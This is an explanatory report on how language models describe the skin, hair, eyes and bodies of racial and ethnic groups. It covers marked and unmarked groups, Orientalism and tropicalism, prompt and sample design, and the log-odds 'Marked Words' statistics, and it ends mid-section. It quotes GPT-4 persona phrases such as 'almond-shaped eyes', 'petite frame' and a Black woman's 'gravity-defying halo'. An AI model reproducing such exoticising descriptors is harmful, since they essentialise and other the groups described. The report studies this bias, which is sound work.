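# Physical appearance stereotypes in language-model descriptions of racial and ethnic groups

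## What the pattern looks like and the ideas needed to study it

Large language models are programs that write text in response to a written request, called a prompt. When prompted to describe a person of a named race or ethnicity, the models tend to repeat the same few details of skin, hair, eyes and body. For some groups, they emphasize those details in admiring, even romantic language. Researchers treat this pattern as a kind of stereotyping, although much of it reads like a compliment.

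Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, printed two examples that show the contrast. OpenAI's model GPT-4 wrote both in May 2023, in answer to a request for a description in the first person. The Asian woman's includes this sentence:

> My dark brown irises seem to hold the stories and secrets of my ancestry.

The White man's includes this:

> I have pale skin, which sometimes reddens in the sun …

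Both sentences report a colour. The man has pale skin that burns, and a line later his eyes are light blue and look brighter on sunny days. The woman's eyes are brown, but they are also said to hold the secrets of her ancestors. Her complexion is later described as "seemingly untouched by time" and her petite frame as "both elegant and unassuming". Her description ties her features to ancestry and temperament, which his does not.

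The pair can't support much more than that. Cheng and colleagues picked the two fragments as illustrations, and the imagined people differ in both race and gender, so the fragments alone can't show which made the difference. Studying the pattern properly requires many more texts and some defined terms. A *persona* is a generated description of one imagined person who belongs to a stated group. A *descriptor* is a word or phrase about that person's skin, hair, eyes, face or body.

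### One description and several hundred

A language model writes a persona one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next one, given the prompt and the text so far. The software usually picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An unlikely pick early on can greatly change the rest of the description, and the same prompt will usually give a different persona on the next run.

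A single output is therefore one draw from a huge set of possible descriptions. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model uses "petite" in 40 of every 100 personas of Asian women and 10 of every 100 personas of White women. A tester who generates one persona of each will find the word only in the Asian woman's about 36 times in 100 (0.4 × 0.9) and only in the White woman's about 6 times in 100. The other 58 times it will be in both or neither, so more often than not the tester will see no difference, even though the model uses the word four times as often for Asian women. With 100 personas of each group, the gap between the two shares will fall between roughly 19 and 41 percentage points in 95 out of 100 repetitions, which is hard to attribute to chance.

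How often a trait appears in descriptions of one group has to be compared with how often it appears in descriptions of others. If dark eyes appeared equally often in every group's personas, their frequency in any one group's would not be evidence that the model treats that group differently. Researchers have to choose which groups to compare, and they usually base that choice on an idea from linguistics.

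### Marked and unmarked groups

English forms most plurals by adding -s to the singular ("eye", "eyes"). Linguists call the plural *marked* and the singular, which has no added ending, *unmarked*. Nikolai Trubetzkoy and Roman Jakobson introduced the distinction in the 1930s, and it soon spread beyond endings. An unmarked word often has two readings. "Lion" can mean any lion or, set beside "lioness", a male one, while "lioness" can only mean a female. In *Marked and unmarked* (1982), the linguist Linda Waugh discussed these as the zero-interpretation, in which the word leaves open whether a feature is present, and the minus-interpretation, in which it implies that the feature is absent.

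Waugh also applied the distinction to social groups, with pairs such as blackness and whiteness or homosexuality and heterosexuality. Cheng and colleagues credit Waugh with the observation that US texts typically mention White people without stating their race but often label other people by race. In his chapter *Marked and Unmarked*, the sociologist Wayne Brekhus (2024) illustrates the asymmetry with Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel *The Scarlet Letter*, in which Hester Prynne's community makes her wear an "A" for adulteress but doesn't make her neighbours wear "ML" for marital loyalist.

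An *unmarked group* is one that people treat as the default and usually mention without a label. A *marked group* is one that they name and describe as differing from the default. The word "lion" can refer to any lion or only to a male. Similarly, "a woman came in" doesn't specify the woman's race, but many American readers will picture a White woman.

Whitehead and Lerner (2009), in *When are persons 'white'?*, used recordings of talk from the 1960s to the early 2000s to study when speakers mention whiteness, the usual default. In one recording, a woman at a workshop on race first says "my father", then some lines later "my white father", when she needs his race to explain the prejudices she grew up with. Whitehead and Lerner also found the asymmetry reversed in some cases. Speakers tend to name a person's race when the listener would otherwise picture someone of the default race, so they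 say "white" when the listener would otherwise picture someone who isn't White.

People also treat some appearances as the default. The sociologist Lisa Wade notes that beige is called "flesh-colored" and that one lotion is for "normal to darker skin", which implies that lighter skin is normal without mentioning it. The linguist Deborah Tannen judged the hair, plain shirts and even beards of the eight men at an academic gathering to be unmarked, but added that a beard might well be marked in a business setting.

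Testers therefore have to choose a default beforehand and justify that choice. Cheng and colleagues chose White as the unmarked race and man as the unmarked gender because English-language models learn largely from web text, where earlier research had found both to be the default. A test in another language or country might need a different baseline. Persona prompts specify the White man's race just as they specify the Asian woman's, so his group is not literally unmarked. Testers can still check whether the descriptions differ in kind when both groups are labeled.

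### When a description is a stereotype

Cheng and colleagues define a *stereotype* as a trait that research has shown to be broadly associated with a group, in a way that supports existing social hierarchies. One of their GPT-4 personas describes a Black man with "a strong, athletic build", a trait that meets both parts of the definition. The association is old and widespread, and it supports a racial hierarchy by praising Black men's bodies in a society that has long disparaged their minds.

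In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined four sets of test sentences that other researchers had built to detect stereotyping. They noted that most accounts of stereotyping involve a harmful difference in power, but that some of the test sentences involved none, such as a pair contrasting a Scottish racehorse with an American one. They accept physical features as a valid subject of study, alongside occupations, emotional traits and so on, but they count plain statements of fact as neither stereotypes nor their opposites. Most people in Korea have dark hair, for example, so describing a Korean woman persona as dark-haired is hardly a stereotype. But that fact doesn't justify calling her hair "silky" or her frame "delicate".

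Cheng and colleagues point out that blond hair, blue eyes and pale skin have historically been treated as an ideal of beauty, one with links to White supremacist thought. Pale skin and blue eyes read as neutral facts in the White man's persona, but such traits can help maintain a hierarchy by flattering the people at the top of it.

A *positive stereotype* is a stereotype worded as praise, such as "strong" for Black women or "delicate" for Asian women. Even when the speaker means it kindly, it assigns a trait to a person based only on their group. A test that searches only for insults will miss every descriptor in the Asian woman's persona.

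*Essentialism* treats a few fixed traits as what makes someone a member of a group. If almond-shaped eyes and straight black hair were what made a woman Asian, a great many women from India or Iran would not count as Asian. Even a common, accurate trait can exclude people in this way when it stands in for the whole group. *Othering* presents a group as fundamentally different from an assumed "us". Ordinary words can do this by implying a comparison without stating it. Cheng and colleagues argue that "petite" and "curvy" only have meaning against some norm of size and shape, and that in these personas the norm is White.

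Some stereotypes apply to an *intersectional group*, one defined by two or more traits at once, such as Latina women. The term comes from the argument that racism and sexism are linked and can together cause harms that neither would cause alone. "Curvaceous," for example, is part of a familiar stereotype of Latina women but not of Latino men, so a tester who compared ethnic groups without separating men and women could easily miss it.

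*Representational harm* is harm that comes from how a group is portrayed, as distinct from the loss of a job, a loan or a service. A screening program that turns down Black applicants causes the second kind of harm by denying them interviews. If a program writes stories in which every Black woman has a "gravity-defying halo" of hair (a phrase from another GPT-4 persona), any harm lies in what readers come to expect of Black women, or in what Black women come to feel others expect of them.

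### Orientalism and tropicalism

*Exoticising language* presents a person as attractive or interesting because they seem foreign, ancient or strange. In *Orientalism*, the most influential account of how such language works, Edward Said (1978) argued that European scholars, novelists and colonial officials together built up "the Orient" as Europe's contrasting image, "a place of romance, exotic beings, haunting memories and landscapes". For the British and French, "the Orient" had long meant mainly India and the Middle East, while Americans were more likely to think of China and Japan. Said argued that Europeans strengthened their own identity by contrasting themselves with this image, and that political power over the region let them impose it.

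Said's example of that power is the novelist Gustave Flaubert's encounter with an Egyptian courtesan, Kuchuk Hanem. Flaubert's account of her became a widely influential model of the Oriental woman, though she never speaks for herself in it. Flaubert, who was foreign, male and comparatively rich, could tell his readers what was typically Oriental about her. A first-person persona is somewhat similar, because the "I" with secrets in her irises reads like an Asian woman talking about herself when a language model generated the words.

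Said acknowledged that real people live in the East and that there is more to their lives than anything Westerners have written about them. He studied the internal consistency of the Western picture, whether or not it matched the place. A tester can similarly try to explain why language models keep describing Asian women's skin as having a golden glow, without having to prove that no Asian woman's skin does.

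Shahid's *Computational Orientalism* (2026) turns Said's argument into a scoring scheme for model output. It counts both romantic and disparaging portrayals as exoticising, because both put the region beyond ordinary understanding. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) defines exoticism as the over-amplification of particular features of a culture, often making the depiction less accurate. It distinguishes exoticism from essentialism by its persistence. The feature appears whatever else the prompt asks for, as when an Egyptian wears a pharaoh's headcloth to cook dinner. The textual equivalent would be a description that mentions a woman's almond-shaped eyes whether she is meeting her in-laws or filing her taxes.

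Distinguishing exoticising from plain description in practice requires separate tests, but the extremes are fairly easy to recognise. Another GPT-4 persona in *Marked Personas*, of a Middle Eastern nonbinary person, has dark hair whose locks "dance on the breeze like the swirling sands of the desert". The only physical details in this description are that the hair is dark and moving, and the desert comparison adds none.

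*Tropicalism* is the counterpart for Latin Americans and people of Latin American descent in the United States. The essay collection *Tropicalizations* uses "tropicalization" to mean giving a place or a people a set of traits and images, which literature, official texts and the media keep circulating. *The Exotic Other* (Martynuska, 2016) lists the usual traits as brown skin, bright colours and rhythmic music, and for women also curvaceous hips and breasts and long brunette hair. It traces the image through the careers of Jennifer Lopez, a New Yorker from a Puerto Rican family, and Salma Hayek, who grew up in Mexico. The trope erases such differences in background. It also presents Latina women as oversexed and available, which gives "curvy" a sexual connotation here that it would not have in a clothing catalogue.

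### Four kinds of descriptor

This report covers text about people, and the descriptors in that text fall into four kinds. All the phrases in the table come from GPT-4 personas that Cheng and colleagues printed.

| Kind | What it covers | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Skin | colour, texture, sheen | "pale skin"; "soft golden glow" |
| Hair | colour, texture, length, style | "a riot of textured coils" |
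| Eyes and face | eye colour and shape, lashes, lips, cheeks, freckles, beards | "almond-shaped eyes"; "full, lush lips" |
| Body size | height, weight, build, curves | "petite frame"; "athletic build" |

Personas also mention headscarves, jewellery, music and religion. These details often appear right beside the bodily ones and can change how a reader interprets them, but they are not descriptors in this sense. A few words are descriptors only in some contexts. "Strong" is a descriptor in "a strong, athletic build" but a judgement of character in "generations of strong Black women", and a program that only counts words will treat the two uses as the same.

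## Collecting descriptions: groups, prompts and samples

Before generating personas, a tester must choose which groups to compare, how the prompt will signal race, what kind of text to request and how many samples to collect. These choices affect how many descriptors appear and how much the groups differ in them. The fullest evidence comes from *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025), which tested five models with nine versions of the same request.

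### Groups and defaults

Cheng and colleagues crossed five racial or ethnic categories (Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and White) with three genders (man, woman and nonbinary person) to get 15 groups. Lutz and colleagues used the same 15, with "Hispanic" in place of "Latine". "Asian" covers people from both Korea and India, but the models' personas aren't spread evenly across the continent. The top ten words that set Asian men apart in the 2025 experiment include "Chinese", "Korean", "Vietnamese" and "Japanese", but not "Indian". Results for "Asian" personas may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would describe an Indian woman.

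Finer categories also have problems. Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?*, compared 20 ethnicities, each divided into women and men. Ten of the 20 are European, while one "African" category covers a whole continent, and none corresponds to Black Americans.

US categories fit other countries badly. In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) had ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot complete stories about characters with South African names between September 2025 and February 2026. "Schalk", an Afrikaner man's name, was given a plan, a bursary and an engineering society to join. "Nompilo Tshuma", a Ndebele or Zulu woman's name, was given a poor neighbourhood and a family that had made sacrifices for her. A US scheme would group Schalk with English-speaking White South Africans, and would group Zulu and Shona characters together as Black.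 The study has only eight stories for each name (two openings, four chatbots), and it examined circumstances and plot, not physical appearance. It supports redrawing the categories for each country, but it can't show how the new categories would affect findings about physical descriptors.

The default also needs checking. Recent evidence supports treating White as the unmarked race in English. *Fabula* (2026), a study of a storytelling tool developed with writers, quotes several who deliberately left out a character's race and got a White character anyway. But models differ. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models to guess a user's race from prompts that contained no clue to it. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B answered "White" nearly every time, while GPT-5.2 mostly answered "Unknown".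 A tester can run a similar check on descriptions by adding some prompts that don't mention race and seeing which group's personas the results resemble. Alternatively, a tester can compare each group with all the others combined, as Siddique and colleagues did, which requires no default and also shows what is distinctive about White personas.

### Nine ways to ask for the same person

Lutz and colleagues began by reviewing 47 papers that had used persona prompts. From these they took three ways of signalling race and gender:

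- an explicit label, as in "a Hispanic woman"
- a form field, as in "a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'"
- a title and surname, as in "Ms. Garcia"

They combined each with three role formats. The direct format uses the wording "You are a Hispanic woman", and the third-person format uses an instruction to "think of" a Hispanic woman. The interview format opens with a short scripted exchange in which an interviewee states a gender and race (or a name). The model then answers the next question as that interviewee.

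The study gave the nine combinations, each in two wordings, to five openly available models from 2024 and early 2025: Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, OLMo-2-32B and OLMo-2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, and Gemma-3-27B from Google. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each model wrote 100 self-descriptions and 100 social media bios for every group, combination and wording. For surnames, each set of 100 consisted of ten texts for each of ten names. In total, each model wrote 27,000 texts per task.

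The main measure was the number of *marked words*, which are words significantly more frequent in texts about a marked group than in texts about the unmarked one (the next section explains the significance test). The count includes all kinds of words, such as "heritage" and "faith" as well as "petite". It measures how much the groups' descriptions differ, and only indirectly how much of that difference concerns appearance.

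Surnames and the interview format gave the fewest marked words in all five models. Using a surname instead of a label lowered the count by 4.5 words (OLMo-2-7B) to 18.9 words (Gemma-3-27B). Using the interview format instead of the direct format lowered it by 3.5 words (OLMo-2-7B) to 15.3 words (Gemma-3-27B). Neither the third-person format nor the exact wording made much consistent difference.

Lutz and colleagues also measured how much the number of marked words varied between groups, using the standard deviation across groups for each type of prompt. They then fitted a regression to estimate how much each feature of the prompt raised or lowered that standard deviation.

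| Feature of the prompt | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | OLMo-2-32B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value: label, direct format, bio | 3.2 | 4.1 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Self-description instead of bio | +3.7 | +3.1 | +12.4 | +5.7 | +6.3 |
| Surname instead of label | −3.5 | −3.2 | −11.4 | −7.3 | −5.9 |
| Form field instead of label | −2.4 | −1.5 | −6.7 | −6.3 | −3.7 |
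| Interview instead of direct | −2.6 | −2.9 | −10.0 | −4.9 | −5.3 |
| Third person instead of direct | −0.6 | +0.8 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.4 |

All the figures are statistically significant except the third-person ones and the form-field figure for Gemma-3-27B. Each estimate is the sum of the applicable figures in a column. For a self-description by Llama-3.3-70B, with a label and the direct format, the estimate is 8.0 + 6.3 = 14.3. With a surname and an interview, it falls to 14.3 − 5.9 − 5.3 = 3.1.

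These effects are large, given that the changes leave the imagined person the same. They also matter for interpreting earlier work, because most researchers have used prompts that bring out large differences between groups. Of the 47 papers, 26 used labels and 4 used names, while 30 used the direct format and 4 used the interview.

### What a name signals

Names may produce fairer descriptions than explicit racial labels partly because the model doesn't register the person's race. When Tonneau and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that a user was Black, it identified the user as Black 99% of the time. When they instead gave it a first name common among Black Americans, it did so in only 9% to 36% of cases, depending on the list of names. For Llama-3.1-8B, the range was 5% to 11%. OLMo-2-7B identified practically all users as White when it was given their names. If a model treats "Ms. Gadson" as a woman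 of no particular race, the absence of marked words in its description shows only that the name was too weak a signal of race to test for stereotypes. These figures are for first names in requests for advice. Surnames in requests for descriptions could work better, so a tester needs to check whether the model infers the intended race from them.

Surnames can also suggest something other than the intended group. Few surnames are distinctive of Black Americans, because most Black Americans share theirs with White Americans. Of the ten on Lutz and colleagues' list, four are French in form (Jeanbaptiste, Pierrelouis, Jeanlouis, Desir) and four are West African. A model described one "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a 35-year-old history enthusiast from Paris. With ten names per group, one misread name can spoil a tenth of that group's sample.

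Nonbinary gender is hard to signal with a name. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) notes that for some groups there is no established list of first names that convey both a race and a nonbinary gender, so it uses unisex names such as Riley and Jordan. But people with unisex names aren't necessarily nonbinary. Lutz and colleagues used the title "Mx." instead.

In tasks other than description, the evidence on labels and names is mixed. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six ways of conveying a user's identity to seven models and found larger differences between groups with explicit labels than with subtler cues. Most of the models in *Moral Safety in LLMs* likewise made less biased decisions when people were identified by name rather than by label. But *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a question-answering test, found that current models mostly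 avoid stereotyped answers when the prompt gives a label or a name, and do worse when it indicates the group only through associated characteristics. Newer models may handle explicit mentions of race better than the models in the 2025 experiment did. Tonneau and colleagues calculated that a test using only one cue would disagree with the majority of cues about the direction of a racial difference about a third of the time. The safest course is to use both a label and names and report the results separately.

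### Refusals and replies in Spanish

Models asked to play a person sometimes refuse or answer as an AI assistant, and Lutz and colleagues removed such replies before counting words. Three of the five models produced almost none (2.4% at most), but Gemma-3-27B produced them up to 100% of the time for some combinations of prompt and group, especially with the interview format and nonbinary personas. This makes Gemma's results harder to interpret, because a smaller sample yields fewer significant words even if the descriptions are just as stereotyped. Smaller samples can't fully explain the interview format's effect, however, since it also lowered the number of significant words in the models that hardly ever refused.

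Small changes in a prompt's wording can determine whether a model refuses. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues tried six prompts on ChatGPT. It never refused two of them, refused two others in 67% and 77% of cases, and always refused the remaining two. They then analysed the texts from the two prompts it never refused. A tester who selects prompts this way should report the refusal rates for each group and prompt, because a model that declines to describe Black women but not White men is already treating them differently.

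Another failure was responding in the wrong language. All the prompts were in English, but about 10% of Hispanic self-descriptions, averaged over the five models, were in another language, compared with less than 1% for every other racial group. The language was evidently Spanish, since "mujer" and "hombre" are among the marked words. The rate varied widely by model and prompt. With a label and the third-person format, 98.8% of OLMo-2-32B's Hispanic self-descriptions and 69.5% of Gemma-3-27B's were not in English. With surnames, the figure was close to zero in nearly every case. Lutz and colleagues interpret the switch as a form of the "perpetual foreigner" stereotype, which treats members of an ethnic minority as outsiders however long they have lived in a country.

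Language switching also distorts the count. Hispanic personas had significantly more marked words than White ones in four of the five models, but some of those are ordinary Spanish words, such as "mi" and "que", that don't describe appearance. A program searching for "skin" and "hair" would also miss "piel" and "cabello". A tester should detect the language of each reply, then either translate the Spanish ones or analyse them separately.

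### Why the smallest model came out best

Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B had the most marked words and the least variety within each group. OLMo-2-7B, the smallest of the five models, had the fewest marked words and the most variety. Size alone doesn't explain the order, because OLMo-2-32B is larger than Gemma-3-27B but had far fewer marked words.

That order is not a ranking of prejudice, and nobody should choose a model by it as if it were.

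OLMo-2-7B may be less sensitive to race. In Tonneau and colleagues' test, it correctly identified Black users only 65% of the time even when the prompt stated their race, compared with 99% for the other two models. The larger models may also be more repetitive. On multiple-choice survey questions, Llama-3.3-70B put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single answer in 88% of cases. A model that concentrates its probability as heavily when it writes will repeat the same few words whenever it describes a given group, and those words will easily pass a significance test. This repetition matters because readers would keep seeing the same phrases, but it is a different fault from having stronger associations.

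### Self-descriptions, bios, stories and forms

How much a description can say about appearance depends on the type of text. In the 2025 experiment, self-descriptions had between 4.4 and 16.4 more marked words than social media bios. The prompt specified a "detailed" self-description, and a longer text has more room to describe features such as eyes and hair.

Prompts for stories produce more plot and less physical description. Cheng and colleagues generated 30 stories for each group, and the words that distinguished marked groups included "determined", "dreams" and, for Asian characters, "martial". A tester who used only stories could find many stereotypes but learn little about how a model describes skin or hair.

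A prompt can also ask for physical appearance directly. Siddique and colleagues had four models then in wide use fill in character sheets for an educational game, with fields that included height, build and the colour of hair, eyes and skin. The prompt gave only first names, ten for each of the 40 groups, and told the models to avoid stereotypes. Each model went through the 400 names three times, completing 1,200 sheets. For Kazuyo, a Japanese woman's name, Claude 3 Opus entered black hair, brown eyes, light skin and a "petite" build.

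Every sheet has an entry for skin, so the groups can differ in how the model describes skin but not in whether it mentions it. To measure such differences, the researchers trained a classifier, a program that guessed the group from the rest of the sheet. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. The classifier was right 18.3% of the time for Llama 3 70B, 21.7% for GPT-3.5, 26.4% for Claude 3 Opus and 33.3% for GPT-4o.

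They then removed one field at a time. When the classifier had to guess only ethnicity, removing skin colour lowered its accuracy by 7.5 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus, 5.0 for GPT-3.5 and 4.7 for GPT-4o, but 0.3 for Llama 3 70B. Religion mattered more than skin colour for all four models. Height mattered most when the classifier had to guess only gender. The smaller changes mean little because the classifier was tested on about 360 sheets per model, so a change of 0.3 points corresponds to one sheet.

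Only open prompts can show how often a model mentions appearance without being asked, such as whether it mentions skin in 80% of Black women's personas and 20% of White men's. A form can't show this because it asks for those details. But if a model calls every Asian woman "petite" whenever it has to state a build, a form will reveal that with far fewer texts than an open prompt.

### Sample size, temperature and length

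The number of texts depends on the smallest difference worth finding. Suppose a descriptor appears in a share *p₁* of one group's personas and *p₂* of another's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

personas per group. For shares of 10% and 40%, that is 29. For 10% and 25% it is 97, for 10% and 20% it is 196, and for 10% and 15% it is about 680. Cheng and colleagues had 90 per group from each model (15 for each of six prompts), which is enough for large differences and not for subtle ones. The formula also assumes one word chosen in advance. Searching through thousands of words takes more texts or a stricter test.

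*Temperature* is a setting that adjusts the model's probabilities before the software picks each word. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5, a word that was four times as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely, so low temperatures make common descriptors look more common than they are. Cheng and colleagues used a temperature of 1, as did Siddique and colleagues. Lutz and colleagues used the temperature each model's developer recommended, which reflects ordinary use but may account for some of the differences between models.

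Length limits affect which details a description includes because they cut off the end of long texts. Cheng and colleagues capped GPT-4 at 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) and GPT-3.5 at 256. Many personas open with the person looking in a mirror, so a tight limit can keep details about eyes and hair but cut off later ones about jobs and hobbies. Models being compared should have the same limit, preferably one that few texts reach.

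### A small design

This plan would suit a first test of one model in US English. It covers women and men in five categories, identified both by labels and by surnames with titles. The two tasks are a self-description in the direct format and a short story. Each task has two wordings, none of which mentions looks, and the temperature is 1.

| Part | Calculation | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the ten groups | 10 groups × 2 cues × 2 tasks × 2 wordings × 50 texts | 4,000 |
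| Descriptions with no race stated | 2 genders × 2 tasks × 2 wordings × 50 texts | 400 |
| Check on the surnames | 50 surnames × 10 guesses at the person's race | 500 |
| Total | | 4,900 |

This gives 100 texts for each combination of group, cue and task, enough to detect a descriptor that appears in 10% of one group's texts and 25% of another's. For surnames, the 50 texts per wording come from ten names with five texts each. The tester should run the surname check first and replace any name that the model usually assigns to another group. The tester counts refusals separately and generates extra texts to replace them. Adding nonbinary people, with "Mx." as the title, would take another 2,200 descriptions.

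## Finding the words that set groups apart

A few thousand personas are too many to compare by eye, but a program can count every word and list the ones that are significantly more frequent for one group than for another. Cheng and colleagues named their version of this step Marked Words. They took the statistics from *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008), which used them to look for the words that separate Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches.

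### Why simple counts mislead

Monroe and colleagues first tried simpler measures on speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted one party's count of each word from the other's, "the", "of" and "and" came out as Republican words because the Republicans had said more. Dividing each count by the party's total number of words fixed this, but very common words still filled the lists because their shares vary most by chance. Ratios instead ranked rare words too high. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times a Democrat's, which put it ahead of "baby" at 5.4, and any word that only one party used had an infinite ratio.

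Ranking the words in personas by the difference in their shares between groups would also fill the list with "the" and "my", and ranking them by ratio would fill it with words that one or two personas happened to use. Monroe and colleagues therefore divide the logarithm of the ratio by a measure of its uncertainty, so a word needs both a large difference and enough occurrences to rank highly.

Many researchers delete common function words such as "or" and "her" before analysing a text. Monroe and colleagues advise against this because these words can carry meaning, as "her" does in a debate about abortion. Function words can matter in personas too. "Or", "could", "might" and "vary" were among the words that set GPT-4's White personas apart, which suggests that those texts listed a range of possible hair and eye colours. Deleting function words would have removed most of this evidence.

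### The calculation

The procedure has five steps:

1. Remove the words that name the group, such as "Asian".
2. Count each remaining word in the marked group's texts and in the unmarked group's.
3. Compute the log-odds ratio, which measures how much more common the word is in the first set, after adding the same small amount of imaginary background text to both.
4. Divide the result by its standard error to get a z-score.
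5. Keep the words with a z-score above 1.96.

The first step, removing group labels, is easy to get wrong. Cheng and colleagues removed them only for a later check, so "asian" and "black" head the lists for their own groups. Lutz and colleagues removed only labels repeated from the prompt, so "latina" still tops their list for Hispanic women, whom the prompt had called "Hispanic". Deleting a label everywhere can also erase a finding. "Black" was one of the words that marked GPT-4's Asian personas, presumably because of their hair. It is safer to delete "black" only where it refers to a person's race, as in "a Black woman".

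For the third step, the odds of a word are the number of times it occurs divided by the number of all other words. The log-odds ratio δ is

δ = ln [(*y₁* + α) / (*n₁* + α₀ − *y₁* − α)] − ln [(*y₂* + α) / (*n₂* + α₀ − *y₂* − α)]

where

- *y₁* and *y₂* are the word's counts in the marked and unmarked texts
- *n₁* and *n₂* are the total numbers of words in those texts
- α is the word's prior weight, the number of times it occurs in the imaginary text
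- α₀ is the total prior, the length of the imaginary text in words

Statisticians call the imaginary text an *informative Dirichlet prior*. It is informative because each word's weight reflects how common the word is in a real background text. If "tall" makes up 0.5% of the background and the prior's weights total 1,000, its weight is 5. Adding the same text to both sets pulls their odds together, most strongly for words with few real occurrences. Monroe and colleagues found that this also removed many function words. On the Republican list, words such as "infant" and "brutal" replaced "the", "you" and "of".

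The standard error is approximately

SE = √[1/(*y₁* + α) + 1/(*y₂* + α)]

and z = δ / SE. If a model used a word equally often for both groups, z would still exceed 1.96 by chance about 2.5% of the time.

The same formula can compare one group with all the others combined. *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of how automated vehicles explain their actions, uses it this way to compare driving situations.

### A worked example

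In an example with invented counts, a tester has 90 Asian and 90 White personas of 100 words each, or 9,000 words per group. The prior has a total weight of 1,000, including 5 for each of the two words of interest.

| Word | Asian personas | White personas | δ | SE | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| almond-shaped | 40 | 0 | 2.20 | 0.47 | 4.7 |
| tall | 30 | 22 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.0 |

For "almond-shaped", the odds are 45/9,955 in the Asian personas and 5/9,995 in the White ones. The ratio is about nine, and its natural logarithm is 2.20. The standard error is √(1/45 + 1/5) = 0.47, so z is 2.20/0.47, or 4.7. Without the prior, the White count would be zero and the ratio infinite. "Tall" is also more frequent in the Asian personas, but a gap of 30 to 22 could easily be chance, so the word fails the significance test.

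The size of the prior can greatly change a word's z-score. With a total of 10,000 and weights of 50, the z-score for "almond-shaped" falls to 3.3, because the imaginary text outweighs the real text. With a total of 1 and weights of 0.005, it falls to 0.6, because the log-odds ratio is enormous but so is its standard error. The method would then miss a word that the model used 40 times for one group and never for the other. *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Xu, Potka and Thomo, 2026) used a total of 1 but also added 0.5 to every count, which would bring z back up to 3.1 in this example. Testers should report the prior along with the word list, because different priors can produce different lists from the same texts.

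### Intersectional groups

For an intersectional group such as Asian women, Cheng and colleagues ran the test twice. They compared the texts about Asian women with all the White personas, then with all the personas of men, and kept only the words that passed both times. A word that the model uses for Asian people of every gender should pass the first test, but it passes the second only if it is also more common for Asian women than for men in general.

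This rule can list a word as distinctive of Asian women even if the model uses it just as often for White women. Suppose a model uses "graceful" 45 times per 9,000 words about women of each race, and never about men or nonbinary people. Only a third of the White personas are women, so the word is three times as frequent in the texts about Asian women as in the White personas overall. With the same prior as before, its z-scores are about 5.2 against White personas and 8.2 against men, which are high enough to put it on the list. "Her" and "she" appear on the published lists for women of colour for the same reason.

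Comparing Asian women directly with White women, and then with Asian men, avoids the problem. In the invented example, the comparison with White women gives a z-score of zero.

### Words that pass by chance

A cutoff of 1.96 is designed for a single test, but a set of personas may contain 2,000 different words. Even if the model treated both groups identically, about 2.5% of those words, or 50, could pass the cutoff by chance. The prior and the low counts of rare words usually reduce that number. Still, a list of 60 marked words could be mostly chance results, and a tester who looks through it for stereotypes will probably find a few.

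The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. *Creating Features from Text Data*, part of an online textbook, applies it to a set of 4,918 keyword tests. The tester converts each z-score to a p-value and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 2,000 words, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 × 1/2,000, the second below 0.05 × 2/2,000, and so on. The tester finds the last word whose p-value meets its threshold, then keeps that word and every word before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the words kept should be false alarms.

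"Almond-shaped", with a z-score of 4.7, would meet this standard even if no other word did. A word with a z-score of 2.0 would meet it only if about nine in ten of all the words tested did too. Xu and colleagues list "rice", with a z-score of 2.003, as a marked word in GPT-4o's product recommendations for Asian customers. The word may well reflect a stereotype, but their data don't establish that by this standard.

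In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models write feedback on the same 600 school essays while varying what the prompt said about the student. As precautions, they required each word to occur at least 30 times and limited their main lists to words that were significant for more than one model. They also repeated the analysis with fewer essays. With 300, about 90% of the top 20 words in each comparison were significant, and with 600 all of them were.

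The researchers also ran the two essay topics separately, which was their most useful check for a study of race. For traits such as achievement and motivation, 63–72% of the top words were the same for both topics. For race and gender, only 24–38% were the same, although many of the others were near-synonyms. A marked word from one prompt may reflect the prompt as much as the model, so persona testers should check which marked words recur when the task changes.

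The formula also counts every occurrence of a word as separate evidence, but a word that appears once in a persona, such as "braid", is likely to appear there again. If the 40 uses of "almond-shaped" came from 15 personas, the true uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives.

### Two cross-checks

Cheng and colleagues repeated the search with two other methods. The first was a *support vector machine*, a type of classifier. For each group, they built one to distinguish its personas from everyone else's (a "one-vs-all" design), using only the relative frequency of each word. They first removed pronouns and explicit references to race and gender, so that the classifier couldn't rely on words like "Asian". They trained each classifier on 80% of the personas and tested it on the rest. The words with the largest weights most strongly indicate the group.

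The average accuracy was 96% for GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-3.5. For comparison, a program that always answered "not this group" would be right 93% of the time with 15 equal groups and 80% of the time with five equal racial groups. Alongside overall accuracy, a tester should report how many of the group's own personas the classifier correctly identifies.

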